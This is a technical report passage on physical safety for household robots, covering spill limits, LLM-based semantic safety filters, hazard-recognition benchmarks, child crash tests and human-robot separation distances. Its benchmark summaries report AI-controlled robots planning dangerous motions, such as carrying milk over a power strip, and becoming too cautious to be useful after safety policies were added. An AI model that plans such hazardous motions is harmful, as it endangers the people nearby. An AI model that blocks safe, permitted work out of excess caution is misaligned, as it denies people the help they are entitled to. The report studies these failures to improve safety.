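A mug of tea with a radius of 4 cm, filled to 1 cm below the rim, can be tilted up to 14° or steadily accelerated at up to about 2.5 m/s² before it spills. Liquid sloshes when the acceleration changes suddenly and can rise to about twice the steady height, so a safer limit is near 1.2 m/s². At that limit, a robot moving at 1 m/s needs about 40 cm to stop. If a child steps out closer than that, the robot must either hit the child or risk spilling the tea. It can avoid this by moving more slowly whenever it carries a hot drink, or by leaving more room in the mug, since a gap of 3 cm would triple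 the permitted acceleration.

### Relations between objects

Objects that are harmless separately can be hazardous in certain arrangements. Tsai and colleagues distinguish two ways a robot could fail when a lamp's cord runs through the handle of a pitcher. The robot may not notice where the cord runs, or it may notice but fail to predict that moving the lamp will pull the pitcher. If it cannot see the cord clearly, it should look from another side or ask the user. They propose a test that changes only the path of the cord and keeps the lamp, the pitcher and the instruction the same. A robot that behaves identically in both versions has missed how the cord connects the lamp to the pitcher.

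Current planners often miss such relations. *SafeRelBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, on simulated household tasks. In 248 of the tasks, one object supported another, contained it or stood close to it in a way that created a hazard. The model had to remove the hazard before taking the risky step, for example by lifting a vase off a table before moving the table. The models completed 52% to 73% of these tasks, but only 16% to 40% safely. On comparable tasks without such relations, the best model completed 91% safely. The models chose from ready-made actions such as "open" and "place on top", so these failures came from the order of the steps rather than from errors in motion.

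Other hazards persist after the task that created them. For example, the limits on a full cup's tilt and acceleration must stay in force until the robot has put the cup down. Tsai and colleagues ask what evidence a robot should have before it lifts such a restriction, and give the example of a robot that is interrupted while rinsing a cloth it used to wipe up paint. A "cleaned" entry in its task log does not show that the paint is gone, so the robot has to inspect the cloth or choose another before it wipes a pale chair. Similarly, it should treat a pan as hot until a sensor measures a safe temperature, even if the stove has been off for some time and the user has made another request.

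### From a camera image to a limit

A robot cannot apply a tilt limit to a cup of tea until its software has recognised the cup. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a safety filter that links recognised objects to limits of this kind. The robot first scans the room with a colour and depth camera, divides the images into objects and labels each one. The software then queries a large language model, GPT-4o, about each pairing of the held object with an object in the scene. The model answers in a fixed format. For a cup of water and a laptop, it answers that the cup must not go above the laptop, the robot should be cautious near the laptop, and the cup must stay upright.

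Each answer becomes a constraint on motion. For "above", the software takes the points that make up the laptop, extends them upwards beyond the robot's reach, and fits a smooth shape around them. This shape defines a function h(x) of the gripper's position x, which is positive outside the forbidden region, zero at its boundary and negative inside. It is therefore a safety margin. The filter requires

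dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

so the margin may shrink only slowly when it is already small. In one demonstration, α(h) was h² normally and h²/4 under caution, which cut the permitted rate of approach to a quarter. The upright rule is softer. It adds a penalty for rotating the gripper, which discourages tilting but does not rule it out. The filter then changes any command that would break a constraint.

Brunke and colleagues tested their filter on a Franka arm, mostly with a person steering. When the arm carried a dry sponge in a scene with books, it broke a constraint 11% of the time with no filter and never with an ordinary collision filter. With a cup of water, it still broke constraints 65% of the time under the collision filter, because the forbidden space above the books was empty. With their own filter, it broke no constraints in any of the 40 test runs. The filter did not slow people down in a small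 study, where they completed 132 transfers an hour with it and 120 without.

The arm kept to the constraints that the software generated, but those constraints may not have covered every hazard. In a separate test with more than 50 correct constraints, GPT-4o found 99% of them when the software queried it about one at a time, though about 40% of the constraints it proposed were unnecessary. It found 78% when the software requested all of them together. Brunke and colleagues adjusted the prompt on the same kind of data until they were satisfied, so 99% is probably optimistic for a new kitchen. The answers are also not detailed enough for a graded requirement, because they distinguish a cup of water from a sponge but not cold water from tea at 85°C.

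Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, take a similar approach to walking and driving robots with their system CORE. A vision-language model looks at the camera image and writes short rules such as "around the wet floor sign", which marks a region as unsafe. Another model finds the sign in the image, and the software projects the region onto a floor map with 20 cm cells. The estimated probability that a cell is safe is the share of observations that marked it safe:

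P(safe) = n_safe / (n_safe + n_unsafe)

The robot may enter cells where this value is at least 0.5. In half of the tests, the robot's ordinary controller steered it toward a forbidden area, and in the other half the route was safe, so the filter had no reason to interfere.

CORE succeeded in 57 of 60 simulated trials and 26 of 30 trials with a four-legged Spot robot. A filter that only avoided obstacles succeeded in half of each set, because it entered every forbidden area. One of CORE's four failures with Spot came from an overcautious rule that blocked a safe route, and the other three came from misidentified objects or misplaced boundaries. In simulation, the model sometimes recognised a hazard only after the robot had reached it. On a fast graphics card, the model took 4.1 seconds per image, long enough for a robot moving at 0.5 m/s to travel 2 m. The hazards were mostly signs, cones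 and machinery, so the results provide little evidence about hot or sharp objects in a gripper.

### How well models recognise danger

Both systems depend on a model's judgement of what is dangerous. Google DeepMind has tested this kind of judgement with successive versions of a benchmark called ASIMOV. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the benchmark and a method for generating written rules for robots from examples of undesirable situations. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, based a second version on injury reports from American hospitals. In one report, a three-year-old had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The models had to name the likely injury, rate its severity and judge whether a proposed action would help.

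The largest models of September 2025 named the likely injury in 92% of written scenarios on average. They scored lower when they had to act on that knowledge, with the best model reaching 74% when judging how an action would change the risk. GPT-5's accuracy in recognising risks was 40 percentage points lower on videos than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 points lower. In another test, the models were given a picture and a rule about the robot's body, such as a maximum load, and had to point to objects the robot could safely handle. They broke the rule in 39% to 75% of cases.

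Newer models follow such rules far better. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, reports from Google's own charts that Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, scored 97.9% on following safety instructions, compared with 47.2% for its predecessor, and 93.0% on detecting people within a metre. Google released the model with the latest version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a human when it is unsure (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Utomo notes that Google's launch post gives no scores for this version and leaves them to a technical report. Google DeepMind still tells users, in the model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), not to rely on the model where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone.

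Tests with real objects show that a model can recognise a hazard and still plan a dangerous route. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let five leading models of autumn 2026 control a robot arm through 13 tasks, most of them ordinary household jobs. They counted a run as harmful if it created a clear danger, such as moving a knife over a hand, even if nobody was hurt. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each had 2 harmful runs, Claude Opus 5.5 had 3, GPT-6.1 Sol had 5 and Grok 4.7 had 10. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, carried a cup of milk over a power strip. The stronger models rarely forgot a hazard from an earlier request, such as a pan that was still heating.

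Zhu and colleagues then gave each model a written safety policy and added a separate model that looked at the camera images and approved or rejected every proposed action. After that, four of the five models had no harmful runs, and Grok 4.7 had 5. A model with no harmful runs in 13 could have a true harm rate of about 20%. The four also became or remained too cautious to be useful around people. None managed to move a cleaver safely around a hand or pass someone a small knife.

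### When the filter enforces the wrong limit

The main weakness of all these systems is that a filter can work perfectly and still enforce the wrong limit. If the software labels a pan of hot oil as an empty pan, the filter will let the robot tilt it over someone's arm. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) notes that current models still make mistakes when they translate a scene into limits on force, region and tolerance, the quantities a graded requirement depends on.

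If a robot carries hot drinks past people ten times a day and recognises the hazard 99% of the time, it makes an unprotected trip about once every ten days. The probability of a scald on any given trip is the probability that the robot misses the hazard multiplied by the probability of a spill on an unprotected trip, and a more reliable filter changes neither probability.

The strict default for unidentified people also suits unidentified objects. The robot would treat an unknown container as if it were full of hot liquid, and an unknown object as if it were sharp and heavy. It would relax a limit only on direct evidence, such as a weight reading from its wrist or a temperature reading from its gripper. A label alone would not be enough. A robot that has to lift a cup anyway can weigh it within a second or two.

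## Children, older people and other vulnerable occupants

A robot arm moving 84 cm above the floor is level with the upper thigh of a man 1.8 m tall and with the head of a three-year-old. For adults, ISO allows an impact of 440 N on the thigh but only 65 N on the face. A robot that applies the adult thigh limit at that height could therefore hit a toddler's face with almost seven times the force permitted on an adult's face.

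A young child has a heavy head on a weak neck. Older people have weaker bones and thinner skin that tears more easily. An adult who feels a gripper closing on a hand usually pulls the hand away, which keeps the contact brief. If a person reacts slowly, the same contact becomes sustained pressing, which has a stricter limit.

Pain limits, and robots that stop when someone shouts, also depend on people being able to report pain. A baby can't say what hurts, and a person with dementia may not. People who have lost feeling in their feet, as some do after years of diabetes, can suffer a minor injury without pain, so a pain limit gives them no early warning.

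### Crash tests with a child dummy

Some of the best evidence on robots hitting children comes from *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* (Paez-Granados and Billard, 2022), which reports tests at a Swiss car crash-test centre. The tests used Qolo, a powered mobility device for people with leg disabilities. Qolo weighed 60 kg on its own, similar to a delivery or cleaning robot, and 133 kg with a dummy passenger. A rail system drove it at a constant speed, and it struck with a flat nylon plate mounted on a force sensor.

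The child dummy was 1.05 m tall and weighed 15 kg. The adult dummy, with the build of an average American man, was 1.8 m tall and weighed 81.5 kg. The researchers ran 14 collisions with the child dummy, at the head, chest and lower legs. They ran five with the adult dummy, all at the shin, where a low bumper would hit. The main speeds were 1.0, 1.5 and 3.1 m/s. The highest is the closing speed when, for example, a robot moving at 1.6 m/s meets a child running towards it at 1.5 m/s.

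For the head, they used the head injury criterion (HIC), a crash-test measure of how hard and for how long a head accelerates. The HIC is the largest value of Δt × ā^2.5 over any interval Δt of up to 15 milliseconds, where ā is the average acceleration in that interval, in multiples of gravity (g). Car-safety testers accept values up to 500, which corresponds to a 5% risk of serious injury.

| Measurement | Robot | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 3.1 m/s |
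|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's head, HIC | 133 kg | 10 | 44 | 549 |
| Child's head, risk of serious injury | 133 kg | None found | None found | 14% |
| Child's chest, risk of serious injury | 133 kg | None found | None found | 51% |
| Child's chest, risk of serious injury | 60 kg | None found | None found | 32% |
| Adult's shin, risk of fracture | 133 kg | 7.7% | 14.9% | 33.2% |

The risk of serious neck injury to the child at 3.1 m/s was 20%.

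The heavier robot hit the child dummy's chest with almost the same peak force as the lighter one, 1.27 against 1.26 kilonewtons. The two-mass model of a collision explains why, because the force depends on the combined mass of the robot and the struck body part, 1/(1/m_R + 1/m_H), which can never exceed the smaller of the two. The dummy's head weighs 2.7 kg, so the combined mass is 2.65 kg with the 133 kg robot and 2.48 kg with a 30 kg humanoid. Paez-Granados and Billard likewise found in simulations that above 20 kg the robot's mass makes little difference to head injuries, and that the risk falls substantially only below 10 kg.

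They conclude that keeping the relative speed under 1.5 m/s reduces the risk of serious injury to below 5%. A broken shin counts only as moderate in their tests (harm grade 4), and its probability was 7.7% even at 1.0 m/s. A specification that limits only serious injuries would allow a robot that breaks a shin in one collision out of 13.

The percentages for the child are less certain than those for the adult. Crash researchers have agreed on injury thresholds for children but not on probabilities, so Paez-Granados and Billard scaled the child's readings to an adult's size and estimated the risk from adult curves. They describe this as the conservative choice. Their dummies could not measure damage to internal organs, and they could not get a suitable female dummy.

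### Concussion at 0.15 m/s

The paper's computer model predicts concussion in children under 18 kg when the robot is moving at only 0.15 m/s. This seems to contradict the crash tests, in which the child dummy's head readings were very low at 1.0 and 1.5 m/s.

The two results differ partly because they concern different injuries. HIC estimates the risk of serious injury, while the model predicts concussion from peak acceleration. A short spike in acceleration can be high without adding much to HIC. The prediction is also an extrapolation, because the researchers fitted the model to head impacts at three speeds, the slowest almost seven times 0.15 m/s.

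Even so, the figure is implausible if 0.15 m/s is the speed at which the robot and the head meet. Paez-Granados and Billard propose 62 g as a limit on peak acceleration. Under a constant 62 g, a head reaches 0.15 m/s in a quarter of a millisecond, after moving about 0.02 mm, which is less than the skin alone would compress.

Both of the model's thresholds are probably speeds of the robot alone, with the child running into it. According to the caption to the model's results, the speeds account for a pedestrian moving at 1.5 m/s, so at the lower threshold the robot and the child would meet at 1.65 m/s. The other threshold, 1.41 m/s for a 5% risk of skull fracture, supports this reading. The paper calls it a relative speed, but the dummy's HIC at 1.5 m/s was only 44. Adding the pedestrian's 1.5 m/s gives 2.91 m/s, close to the roughly 3.0 m/s at which the measured values cross 500.

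On that reading, slowing the robot does little to prevent concussion, because nine tenths of the impact speed comes from the child's own movement. Padding does much more: in the model, a rubber surface reduced peak acceleration by up to 82% compared with nylon, and a softer plastic reduced injury levels by 29%. A home specification should therefore require soft material on every part of the robot that a toddler's head can reach, whatever the robot's speed limit.

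### Falls after a collision

Paez-Granados and Billard also measured how hard the dummies hit the ground after a collision. They estimated a more than 50% chance of serious head injury from the fall in seven of the 14 child trials and in one of the three trials in which the adult dummy fell. Their overall figures, 70% of cases at low speed and 66% at high speed, are hard to reconcile with those counts. In 18% of cases, the shoulders hit the ground first and the head was not injured.

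The robot's speed made little difference to these injuries. A head that drops freely from a height of 1 m lands at 4.4 m/s, faster than any robot in the tests. But the floor was concrete, and a dummy can't take a step or put out a hand. The figures therefore describe what happens once somebody falls without bracing, and the risk from a push also depends on whether the person falls at all:

p(injury) = p(push) × p(fall | push) × p(injury | fall)

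The middle term varies most from person to person. In a simple model, a person standing still is an upside-down pendulum with its centre of mass at height h. A push that gives the body a speed v shifts the balance point by v√(h/g), and if the shift exceeds the distance to the edge of the feet, the person has to step or fall. Suppose a 30 kg humanoid walks into a 15 kg toddler at 0.43 m/s, the speed that ISO's chest limit allows. Both then move at about 0.29 m/s. With h at 0.6 m, the balance point shifts by 7 cm, roughly as far as a toddler's feet extend. For a 60 kg adult the shift is about 4 cm, which a healthy person can withstand without moving their feet but a frail person may not. A home specification therefore needs a limit on how fast a push may set someone moving, separate from the limit on force.

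### Robots that fall on people

A two-legged robot can also fall over. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International ranks stability as the first safety concern for humanoids and notes that no current standard fully addresses it. Prather also led a working group of more than 60 people for the engineering association IEEE. The group called for standards on dynamic balance, on how a robot should behave as it falls and on predicting the risk, according to The Robot Report.

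A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Treat a humanoid 165 cm tall and weighing 30 kg, about the size of NEO, as a rigid bar that topples around its feet. A toddler whose head is 1 m above the floor is standing 1 m away. The bar reaches the head after tipping through θ = 45°, at a distance r = 1.41 m along its length L, with a speed of

v = r √[3g(1 − cos θ)/L] ≈ 3.2 m/s

That speed is slightly higher than in the fastest head impact in the EPFL tests, and the effective mass at that point is about 14 kg. A soft cover would reduce the force of the blow, but not the weight resting on the person afterwards. Lying across a child's chest, the robot could press with up to 294 N, twice ISO's limit for an adult chest, and a frail person may be unable to push it off. An emergency stop doesn't solve the problem, because cutting the power can make a robot that balances actively fall over.

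### Children kicked at public shows

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang, China, kicked a boy in the abdomen. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, the robot was probably a Unitree G1 and was performing close to children without clear barriers. The boy's mother said he was not seriously harmed, and the cause of the kick remains unknown. VICE's *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (2026) gives the robot's weight as roughly 70 pounds (32 kg).

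An accident the previous November was worse. During a kindergarten trip to a science museum in Xiangyang, a humanoid robot took two steps forward and kicked a five-year-old girl in the face as she stood still. A kick at that height would have hit an adult near the waist. The girl lost four baby teeth and needed stitches. The museum told the Chinese news service 紫牛新闻 that the operator had misjudged the safe distance during a rehearsal (*5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落*, 2026). The girl's mother said her daughter had since lived mostly on liquid food and had five laser treatments for the scar.

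OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) describes the girl as seriously injured, but lost teeth and a cut lip normally count as minor on the AIS, which makes this grade 3. Because the AIS mainly reflects the threat to life, a specification for homes with children should move injuries that scar the face or damage growing teeth up a grade.

OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) records that in March 2026 a dancing humanoid in a Shaanxi shopping mall hit a child in the face with its arm and continued its routine. These incidents all happened at shows, and the Xiangyang robot had a human operator, so they can't be used to estimate how often a learned policy would hurt a child at home. They are still a strong reason not to let a robot move fast near children when the only safeguard is an operator's judgement of distance.

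### Missing measurements

There is no table of pain or injury limits for children comparable to ISO's table for adults. Researchers cannot ethically test children's pain thresholds by hitting them with a pendulum, so the gap will probably remain, and designers will have to rely on dummies, accident records and scaling. Some occupants need evidence specific to them, and Pagliarani and colleagues give the example of a premature infant, whose head and airway no general limit covers.

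Paez-Granados and Billard cite estimates that the risk of a shin fracture is 1.68 times as high for men over 70 and 1.89 times as high for women over 70. No comparable figures exist for the force or energy at which a robot's edge tears older skin.

The best evidence on cuts to fingers is the pig-paw study by Kirschner and colleagues, in which the moving masses represented an adult's arm. The whole arm of a 15 kg child weighs less than 1 kg, so it would recoil more easily from a blow. But a trapped finger can't recoil, and the same force produces about twice the pressure on a finger half as wide. Designers can avoid this problem as toy makers do, by making each gap at a joint either too narrow for a child's finger to enter or too wide to trap it.

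Pets have no force limits either. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), the safety standard for personal care robots, covers domestic animals "where appropriate" and puts them in the same category as property. Until somebody measures suitable limits, a robot should avoid contact with a cat or dog and stop if one gets in its way.

### Three ways to encode vulnerability

A specification can multiply each adult limit by a factor for the class of person, require the robot to detect who is present and adapt, or assume that the most fragile occupant is always present.

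Fixed factors are the easiest to certify, and the fracture estimates show how to derive one. If the factor of 1.89 applies to the EPFL figures, a woman over 70 who is hit at 1.0 m/s has about a 15% risk of a broken shin, the same risk as the dummy has at 1.5 m/s. Protecting her equally would require cutting the speed limit by a third. The household could list its members when it sets up the robot, so the robot would not need to recognise anyone. But age is a poor guide to frailty, and a factor that suits the average 75-year-old will be too loose for some and too strict for others. The list would also be incomplete whenever a grandchild visits. Operators of robot shows in China already use a crude version of this approach, restricting interaction by age and height. One operator says in 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026) that the industry has no common standard and that such measures are voluntary.

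Detection can follow people as they come and go, and Paez-Granados and Billard favour it. Its errors have very unequal costs. Mistaking an adult for a toddler wastes a few seconds, while the opposite mistake applies the wrong limit to the person it can hurt most. Suppose that a robot passes a toddler λ times an hour, fails to recognise the child with probability ε, and then causes harm of grade g or worse with probability h_g. To stay under the ceiling P_g, it needs

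ε ≤ P_g / (λ h_g)

If the robot passes the child twice an hour and each failure to recognise the child has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a grade 4 injury, it can fail at most once in 200 passes to stay within a ceiling of one such injury per 100,000 hours. Cameras also cannot detect many vulnerabilities, including brittle bones and early pregnancy.

The robot would have to watch everyone in the home and infer their age or state of health. Paez-Granados and Billard propose labelling people by age or gender under data-privacy guidelines, but a label such as "frail" is medical information that many people would not want an appliance to store. Height and walking speed reveal less, and the robot can measure both with a depth sensor and delete the measurements within seconds. A robot that relied on height would also treat someone in a wheelchair as a child, which is an error on the safe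 side.

A robot that always assumes the most fragile occupant is present does not need to recognize people or collect personal data. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) applies the same logic to contact, stating that a robot that cannot tell clamping from free contact must always assume clamping. Such an assumption can slow a robot considerably. The same paper cites tests in which critical skin injuries began at speeds 5 to 20 times higher when the body part was free to recoil than when it was clamped. A robot that always kept to 0.15 m/s, the speed that protects an adult's face from one research arm, would take 40 seconds to cross a 6 m room.

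Taken to its extreme, this approach keeps robots away from people altogether until the robots are 100% safe, as Ulanoff (2026) demands in *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it*. No moving machine can meet that condition, and the demand would deny robots' help to people who need physical assistance. Limits that are too low can also cause injuries. A robot that takes a third of a 60 kg person's weight as they stand up has to apply about 200 N. If a limit meant for a toddler makes the robot let go, the person may fall.

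Many older people would also find it patronising if a robot treated them as fragile in their own kitchen. A reasonable compromise is to let competent adults relax the limits on discomfort and brief pain for themselves, but not the limits on injury or those that protect anyone else. The robot would then only need to confirm that the person it is touching is the adult who relaxed the limits.

In *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships*, a May 2026 interview in IEEE Spectrum, Jae-Seong Lee criticises how the committees revising ISO's personal care standard decide who the default person is. Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, points out that older adults are often the main intended users of care robots but have no systematic representation in the working groups. Lee argues that a committee must choose whose gait and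 whose tolerance for risk count as normal, and can only decide whether to do so openly. Lee gives no membership figures, but the criticism fits the contact limits, which come from tests on healthy adults. Older members could not supply the missing data on skin and bone, but they could tell the committee how slow a robot they would accept in exchange for fewer bruises, which crash tests cannot measure.

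## Distance and speed around people

Distance from a robot is not a harm or a benefit in itself. A robot can stand 10 cm from somebody for an hour without hurting them. But distance gives a moving robot time to stop, so it mainly affects the probability side of risk. For injuries from contact,

p_g ≈ (contacts per hour with the moving robot) × p(harm of grade g or worse | contact)

Keeping distance from people makes a collision less likely, while limits on force and held objects make it less harmful. Speed affects both likelihood and harm, because a faster robot needs more room to stop and hits harder if it doesn't stop in time.

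### The protective separation distance

The protective separation distance, S_p, is the smallest distance at which a robot can still stop before an approaching person reaches it. Engineers use the term speed and separation monitoring for a system that tracks people and adjusts the robot's speed to keep this distance. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

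S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a robot is moving at 0.5 m/s and a person is walking straight towards it at 1.6 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 s to react and another 0.3 s to brake to a stop.

| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's travel until the robot stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| S_r | The robot's travel while it reacts | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.05 m |
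| S_s | The robot's travel while it brakes | ½ × 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.075 m |
| C | How far a hand can intrude before the sensor detects it | Assumed | 0.2 m |
| Z_d + Z_r | Uncertainty in the positions of person and robot | Assumed | 0.1 m |
| S_p | Total | | 1.07 m |

The factor of ½ appears because a robot that brakes steadily to a stop averages half its initial speed. Podgorelec, Uran and colleagues (2023) make the same simplification in *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*.

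NKBA's *Kitchen Planning Guidelines* (2022) recommend a work aisle at least 1.067 m wide for one cook and 1.219 m for several. A robot that keeps its distance at this speed therefore can't pass a cook in a standard aisle and has to stop whenever the cook steps back from the counter towards it.

The person's own movement accounts for 60% of the total distance, so faster reactions and braking help more than a small cut in the robot's speed. If a learned policy carries out one second of actions before it takes a new sensor reading, and no other sensor detects people, the reaction time rises to 1.1 s and the distance to about 3.2 m.

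The result also depends on how fast the person might move. ISO 13855, the standard on where to place safety sensors, uses 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for a reaching arm, according to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*. The standard itself, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), excludes running, jumping and falling, and covers only people aged 14 and over. For a child running at 3 m/s, the distance in the example grows to 1.63 m.

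A designer can also make the distance look small by assuming a slow person. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes maximum speeds of 0.8 m/s for the person and 0.3 m/s for the robot arm. With the paper's other values, this gives a distance of about 0.35 m. If the person walked at normal speed, the same arm would need 0.53 m. A home specification should state the assumed human speed next to any claimed distance.

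### Speed that falls with distance

A robot can keep working near people if it slows down as they get closer. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a simple version for factory arms. The arm stops at an inner boundary d₀, moves at its normal speed v_nom beyond an outer boundary d₁, and follows a straight ramp in between:

v = v_nom × (d − d₀) / (d₁ − d₀)

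The formula for S_p shows where to put the boundaries. If the robot brakes at a constant rate a, its stopping time is v/a. Solving for the speed then gives

v_max = √[v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(S − A)] − aT_r − v_h

Here S is the current distance, v_h is the person's speed, T_r is the reaction time, and A is the sum of the allowances C, Z_d and Z_r. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) likewise turns the current distance into a speed limit. The robot in the example brakes at 1.67 m/s², which gives these limits:

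| Distance to person | 0.5 m | 0.75 m | 1.0 m | 1.5 m | 2.0 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted speed | 0.04 m/s | 0.26 m/s | 0.45 m/s | 0.80 m/s | 1.11 m/s |

The robot can now work slowly 75 cm from the cook instead of stopping. A straight ramp between two points on this curve is also safe, because it lies slightly below the curve.

The permitted speed reaches zero at 0.46 m, so a robot that relies on distance alone can never hand anyone a mug. To come closer, it must instead move slowly enough that a collision would stay within the contact-force limits. Himmelsbach and colleagues describe earlier factory research that combined the two methods, with an arm that slowed near a worker and stopped completely only on contact.

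The speed limit fails if the robot doesn't see the person. A child behind a kitchen island may first come into view half a metre away, when the robot is already moving too fast. The robot can allow for this by assuming that someone is about to step out from the nearest hidden spot. It would then move at no more than 0.45 m/s when it was 1 m from a blind doorway, and slow down further as it got nearer.

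When a child is running at 3 m/s, the robot's speed limit at a distance of 1 m falls from 0.45 to 0.20 m/s. The child can still run into a robot that has stopped in time, so the robot also needs padding. If the software measures the distance to a person's trunk, an outstretched hand may be 60 cm closer to the robot than the measured distance.

### Time limits and carried objects

Time to contact is the distance between a robot and a person divided by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. Wojcikiewicz, Billard and Paez-Granados (2026), in *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots*, used a similar measure. They counted a pedestrian as interacting with a robot if the two would come within 0.8 m of each other in three seconds or less, assuming neither changed speed or direction. A home robot could use time to contact as a limit, for example by slowing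 down whenever contact is less than two seconds away. It could then follow closely behind somebody who is walking away, which a fixed minimum distance would prevent.

A limit based only on time to contact works badly when people suddenly start moving or change direction. A person standing 2 m in front of a robot moving at 0.5 m/s is four seconds from contact. If they start walking towards it, the time drops to just under one second. Reaching for the robot from a standstill causes the same sudden drop, and the robot has no speed measurement at first for a person who steps out from behind a door. A time limit therefore needs a minimum distance as well.

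The required distance should also depend on what the robot is carrying. If a robot with a full mug of tea limits its braking to 1.2 m/s², as in the earlier spill calculation, the protective distance at 0.5 m/s rises from 1.07 to 1.28 m. At 1 m/s it is 2.31 m. A knife that sticks out 20 cm adds 20 cm to the distance, since the robot has to measure from the tip of the blade.

Stopping is less useful when a robot is carrying an object such as a knife or mug, because a person can still be hurt by walking into it. A large object, such as a laundry basket, can also block the robot's cameras, so the robot may need extra room when carrying one. There is also little evidence on the distances people find comfortable. Oechsner and colleagues (2025) knew of no systematic study of how the object being handed over affects the distance people prefer.

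### Predicting where people will move

A robot that could predict people's movements would need less room than worst-case rules require. Those rules assume that a person may head straight for the robot at any moment, which most people don't do. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) use the person's measured acceleration to predict the smallest gap between person and robot during a stop. They argue that the usual assumption that the person moves at constant speed causes needless halts.

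Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, make longer predictions from two cameras. Their software locates the person's joints, and a neural network predicts where each joint will be until the robot could stop. The network also estimates its own uncertainty, but this estimate may be wrong. The team corrects it with conformal prediction, a method that sets error bounds from past mistakes. For recordings that the network has not trained on, they calculate

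score = (distance between predicted and actual position) / σ

where σ is the network's estimated standard deviation in its least certain direction. They then choose a value α that only a small share of the scores exceed. When the robot is running, it must stay out of a sphere of radius ασ around each predicted joint position.

These spheres were 7.6 times smaller by volume than the worst-case regions, or roughly half as wide. Thumm and colleagues estimate with 99.999% confidence that dangerous failures occur at a rate of no more than 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is just inside the range for performance level d, a reliability class that factory robots working with people commonly have to meet. They note that this class has other requirements besides a low enough failure rate.

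The figure would be much worse in a home because it assumes that a person spends only 2.3 minutes per hour in the robot's workspace. If someone is nearby for 30 minutes per hour, and failures rise in proportion, the bound becomes about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, over ten times the maximum for that class.

The bounds also hold only for movements similar to those in the calibration recordings. When the software detects an unfamiliar pose, it keeps using its earlier prediction, which reduced interruptions by 24%. The system assumes that exactly one person is present throughout, so its guarantee doesn't cover a toddler who runs in from the hall. It also can't cover a hand the cameras never see. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a planner that adjusts its safety bounds during operation. This could help when someone moves unusually for a while,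 but probably not with the first sudden reach.

Pagliarani and colleagues propose a stricter use of confidence bounds. Before each action, the robot makes a pessimistic estimate of its safety margin. The true margin should fall below this estimate in only a small, known share of test trials. If the estimate is not positive, the robot switches to a fallback. They also recommend tests with blocked views and sensor noise to check that the robot becomes more cautious, and less cautious again once it can see clearly.

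### How close people like robots to be

Researchers often compare the distances people keep from robots with the zones that the anthropologist Edward Hall described for distances between people. The intimate zone extends to 0.45 m, the personal zone to 1.2 m and the social zone to 3.6 m. Distances from robots vary too much to fit these zones neatly. In *Come Closer* (2023), participants kept between 0.23 and 2.08 m from a robot receptionist.

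Wojcikiewicz and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 27 studies in which gender, broad type of appearance and whether the person or the robot approached had small or inconsistent effects. *SensHRPS* (2025), however, cites reviews in which people often preferred more space around taller or more humanlike robots. It also notes that methods vary widely between studies, which may explain the disagreement. The underlying data are also rough. In *Data for: How much distance do humans keep towards robots?*, Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) report that they had to get some of the values for their meta-analysis by email or estimate them from published figures.

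The largest recent study, by Wojcikiewicz and colleagues, used recordings of real crowds in Europe, North America and Asia. Its analysis of how people walk covered about 26,000 moving pedestrians from two main datasets. In Lausanne, where the robot was a mobility device with a rider, pedestrians left about 0.4 m more space for each additional 1 m/s of robot speed, and half as much in dense crowds. In Austin, Texas, people in light crowds left up to 0.23 m more room around the faster robots than around other pedestrians, but only 0.05 m more in dense crowds. The robots and locations differed, so speed may not be the only cause.

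Laboratory experiments control these factors better. In *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*, Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2022) had 32 people walk past a Pepper humanoid moving at 0.35 m/s. The participants rated their comfort from 1 to 7. The average was 4.1 when the robot's centre passed 50 cm from theirs and 6.7 at 110 cm. Comfort C rose with distance d along the curve

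C(d) = 1 + a₀[1 − exp(−d²/2σ²)]

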